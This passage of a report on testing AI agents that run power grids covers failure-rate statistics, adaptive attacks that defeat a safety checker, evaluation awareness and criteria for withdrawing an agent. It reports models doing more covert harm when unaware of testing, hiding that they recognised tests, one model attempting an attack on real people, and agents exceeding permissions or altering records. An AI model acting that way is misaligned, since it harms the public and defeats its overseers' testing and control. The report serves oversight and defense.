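Whether 1% is good enough depends on how often such cases occur. With 200 cases a year, a 1% failure rate would mean two unsafe acts a year, while 0.1% would mean one every five years. If the agent fails once in 300 trials, the upper limit on its failure rate rises to about 1.6%, and the company would need around 475 trials in total, with no second failure, to bring it back to 1%. The company can't fix the agent, drop the failure and count the other 299 trials as a clean record, because the repaired agent is a different agent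 and needs new trials.

Trials count as independent only if each one gives the testers new information. Running ten scenarios thirty times each produces 300 results, but they mostly show how the agent handles those ten. Xia found no violations in 174 requests, which puts an upper limit of 2.1% on the violation rate if the requests are independent. But they came from 29 grid situations, each given to three models under two attacks. If the repetitions added no information, the limit would be about 10%, and the right figure is somewhere between the two.

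Cost is no longer a serious obstacle to testing in simulation. Xia's 1,500 runs cost 61 dollars in model fees, so 3,000 would cost about 120 dollars. Running 3,000 scenarios with staff, at two a day, would take more than eight years even if half of every week were spent on exercises, and the operators would have learned the answers long before the end. A company can therefore demonstrate low failure rates only in simulation, the least realistic stage of testing, and it should say so when it reports them.

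### Opponents who adapt

A failure rate measured in random trials can understate the risk from an attacker, who chooses the situation the agent faces. An agent that acts unsafely in 1 of every 10,000 situations has about a 74% chance of getting through 3,000 random trials without a failure. An attacker who finds an unsafe situation and can recreate it may succeed every time.

Xia's new checker, for example, approved 3.1% of unsafe requests under an attack that Xia had designed against the ordinary checker. It approved 87% under an attack designed against the new checker, because it still took one of its inputs from the suspect data. Xia replaced that input with a value the operator had set, but an attack designed against the repaired version still succeeded 20% of the time.

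Xia fixed the attack methods before opening a fresh set of 300 cases, so the results did not come from tuning the attacks to those cases. But the attacker could choose only from a prepared collection of attacks, and an attacker with more time might do better.

A company can test how the agent handles attacks by giving its security staff, or an outside team, full knowledge of the agent and a simulated grid to attack. The result is a description of the effort and findings, such as "four people spent six weeks and found three ways to cause an unnecessary line outage, two of which we have closed," rather than a failure rate. If a second team soon finds more, the agent isn't ready for wider authority.

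The US Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) introduces Stormbreaker, a test environment that can make a scenario steadily harder until the model fails. Such a test may show, for example, that an agent copes with three conflicting readings but fails with five, which is more useful than knowing only that it passed. Stormbreaker extends Mjölnir, a testbed that the department announced in April for AI models used in energy operations.

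Testing cannot prove that the agent has no weaknesses left for an attacker to find, so the limits on its authority have to stay in place however well it performs.

### Agents that suspect a test

Tests are also less informative if the agent behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that such models are getting harder to oversee. In 96% of runs of one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site ifeng.

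That figure is limited evidence about grid agents because it comes from one model in one kind of test, which did not involve running a grid. A model that considers whether it is being tested has also not necessarily concluded that it is, and it may act the same way in either case. An agent that sees only voltages and breaker positions may have less reason to suspect a test, although a dramatic simulated attack could make it suspicious.

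An agent's suspicion that it is being tested matters if it changes the agent's behaviour, and there is less evidence on this. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of its audits of the same model. Anthropic did not report the size or direction of the effect. In experiments that Hobbhahn (2025) describes in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of being tested, and less when researchers added it. If the same is true of a grid agent, it will behave better in tests than in service.

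The agent's notes don't reliably show whether it has recognized a test. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, an earlier Claude model correctly identified tests 80% of the time but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's warning, that some properties that make models easy to oversee are weakening faster than the researchers had expected.

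On a grid, mistaking a real attack for an exercise may be worse than the reverse. An agent could make this mistake because real attacks are rare and strange. Something similar happened in July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people during one of AISI's security tests. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the situation in simulation and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated too. They advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model thought nothing was real. A company should also take it seriously when its agent disconnects a hospital in a simulator.

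The company can measure whether the agent behaves differently in the simulator than on the live grid. During silent running, it records the live data the agent receives and the agent's proposals. A month later, it plays the same data to the agent in the simulator. If the agent proposes intervening in 30 of 500 cases live but in only 12 of the same cases in the simulator, something about the setting is changing its behaviour. The testers can also run a simulated case twice, once with a message that calls it an exercise and once without. The permissions in the control system should be identical in every setting.

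### Withdrawing and retesting the agent

An operator can suspend the agent within seconds, and the company will already have set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems. Withdrawal is a slower decision. It means that the agent may not return to service until it has passed its tests again. A company could reasonably withdraw its agent if:

- it tried to exceed its permissions or alter its own records, even if the control system stopped it;
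- it proposed an action that would have broken the N-1 rule, and the evidence available at the time showed this;
- it failed to escalate a decision that only a person could take;
- it told an operator that an event was an attack, or was not, without evidence that could support the claim;
- its results in service are clearly worse than in testing.

A single occurrence is enough to meet any of the other conditions, but the last one needs a numerical limit. If the agent intervened needlessly in 2% of test cases, the company should expect about 4 needless interventions in 200 live cases. At that rate, ten or more would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, so ten is a sensible limit.

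An agent that tested well can get worse after an update without anyone noticing. In Xia's experiment, adding written safety rules to the models' instructions changed the number of violations caused by wrong grid records from 4 to 1 for Haiku, but from 1 to 4 for Sonnet and from 0 to 2 for Opus. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they give no reason to assume that a sensible new instruction makes an agent safer.

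| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new model version | Everything except the exercises, then live use with reduced authority |
| New instructions or software tools | Simulation, matched cases and a short period of silent running |
| New meters, controllers or lines | Tests with real controllers, and all cases that involve the new equipment |
| Wider authority | Every stage, including an exercise with staff |

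Stormbreaker lets testers change one component at a time, such as the instructions or the tools, and measure the effect. A company should also update its deployed agent one component at a time where it can. If it replaces the model and rewrites the instructions on the same day, and needless interventions double, it will not know which change to reverse. Its contract with the supplier should forbid unannounced changes to the model.

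Once engineers have used a test case to repair the agent, a pass on that case shows only that the repair worked. The company therefore needs to keep some cases out of development, and it should add every real incident and near miss to its collection of test cases.

Some updates can't wait, such as those that close a security hole attackers are already using. The company can install these immediately and limit the agent to giving advice until it passes the tests again.
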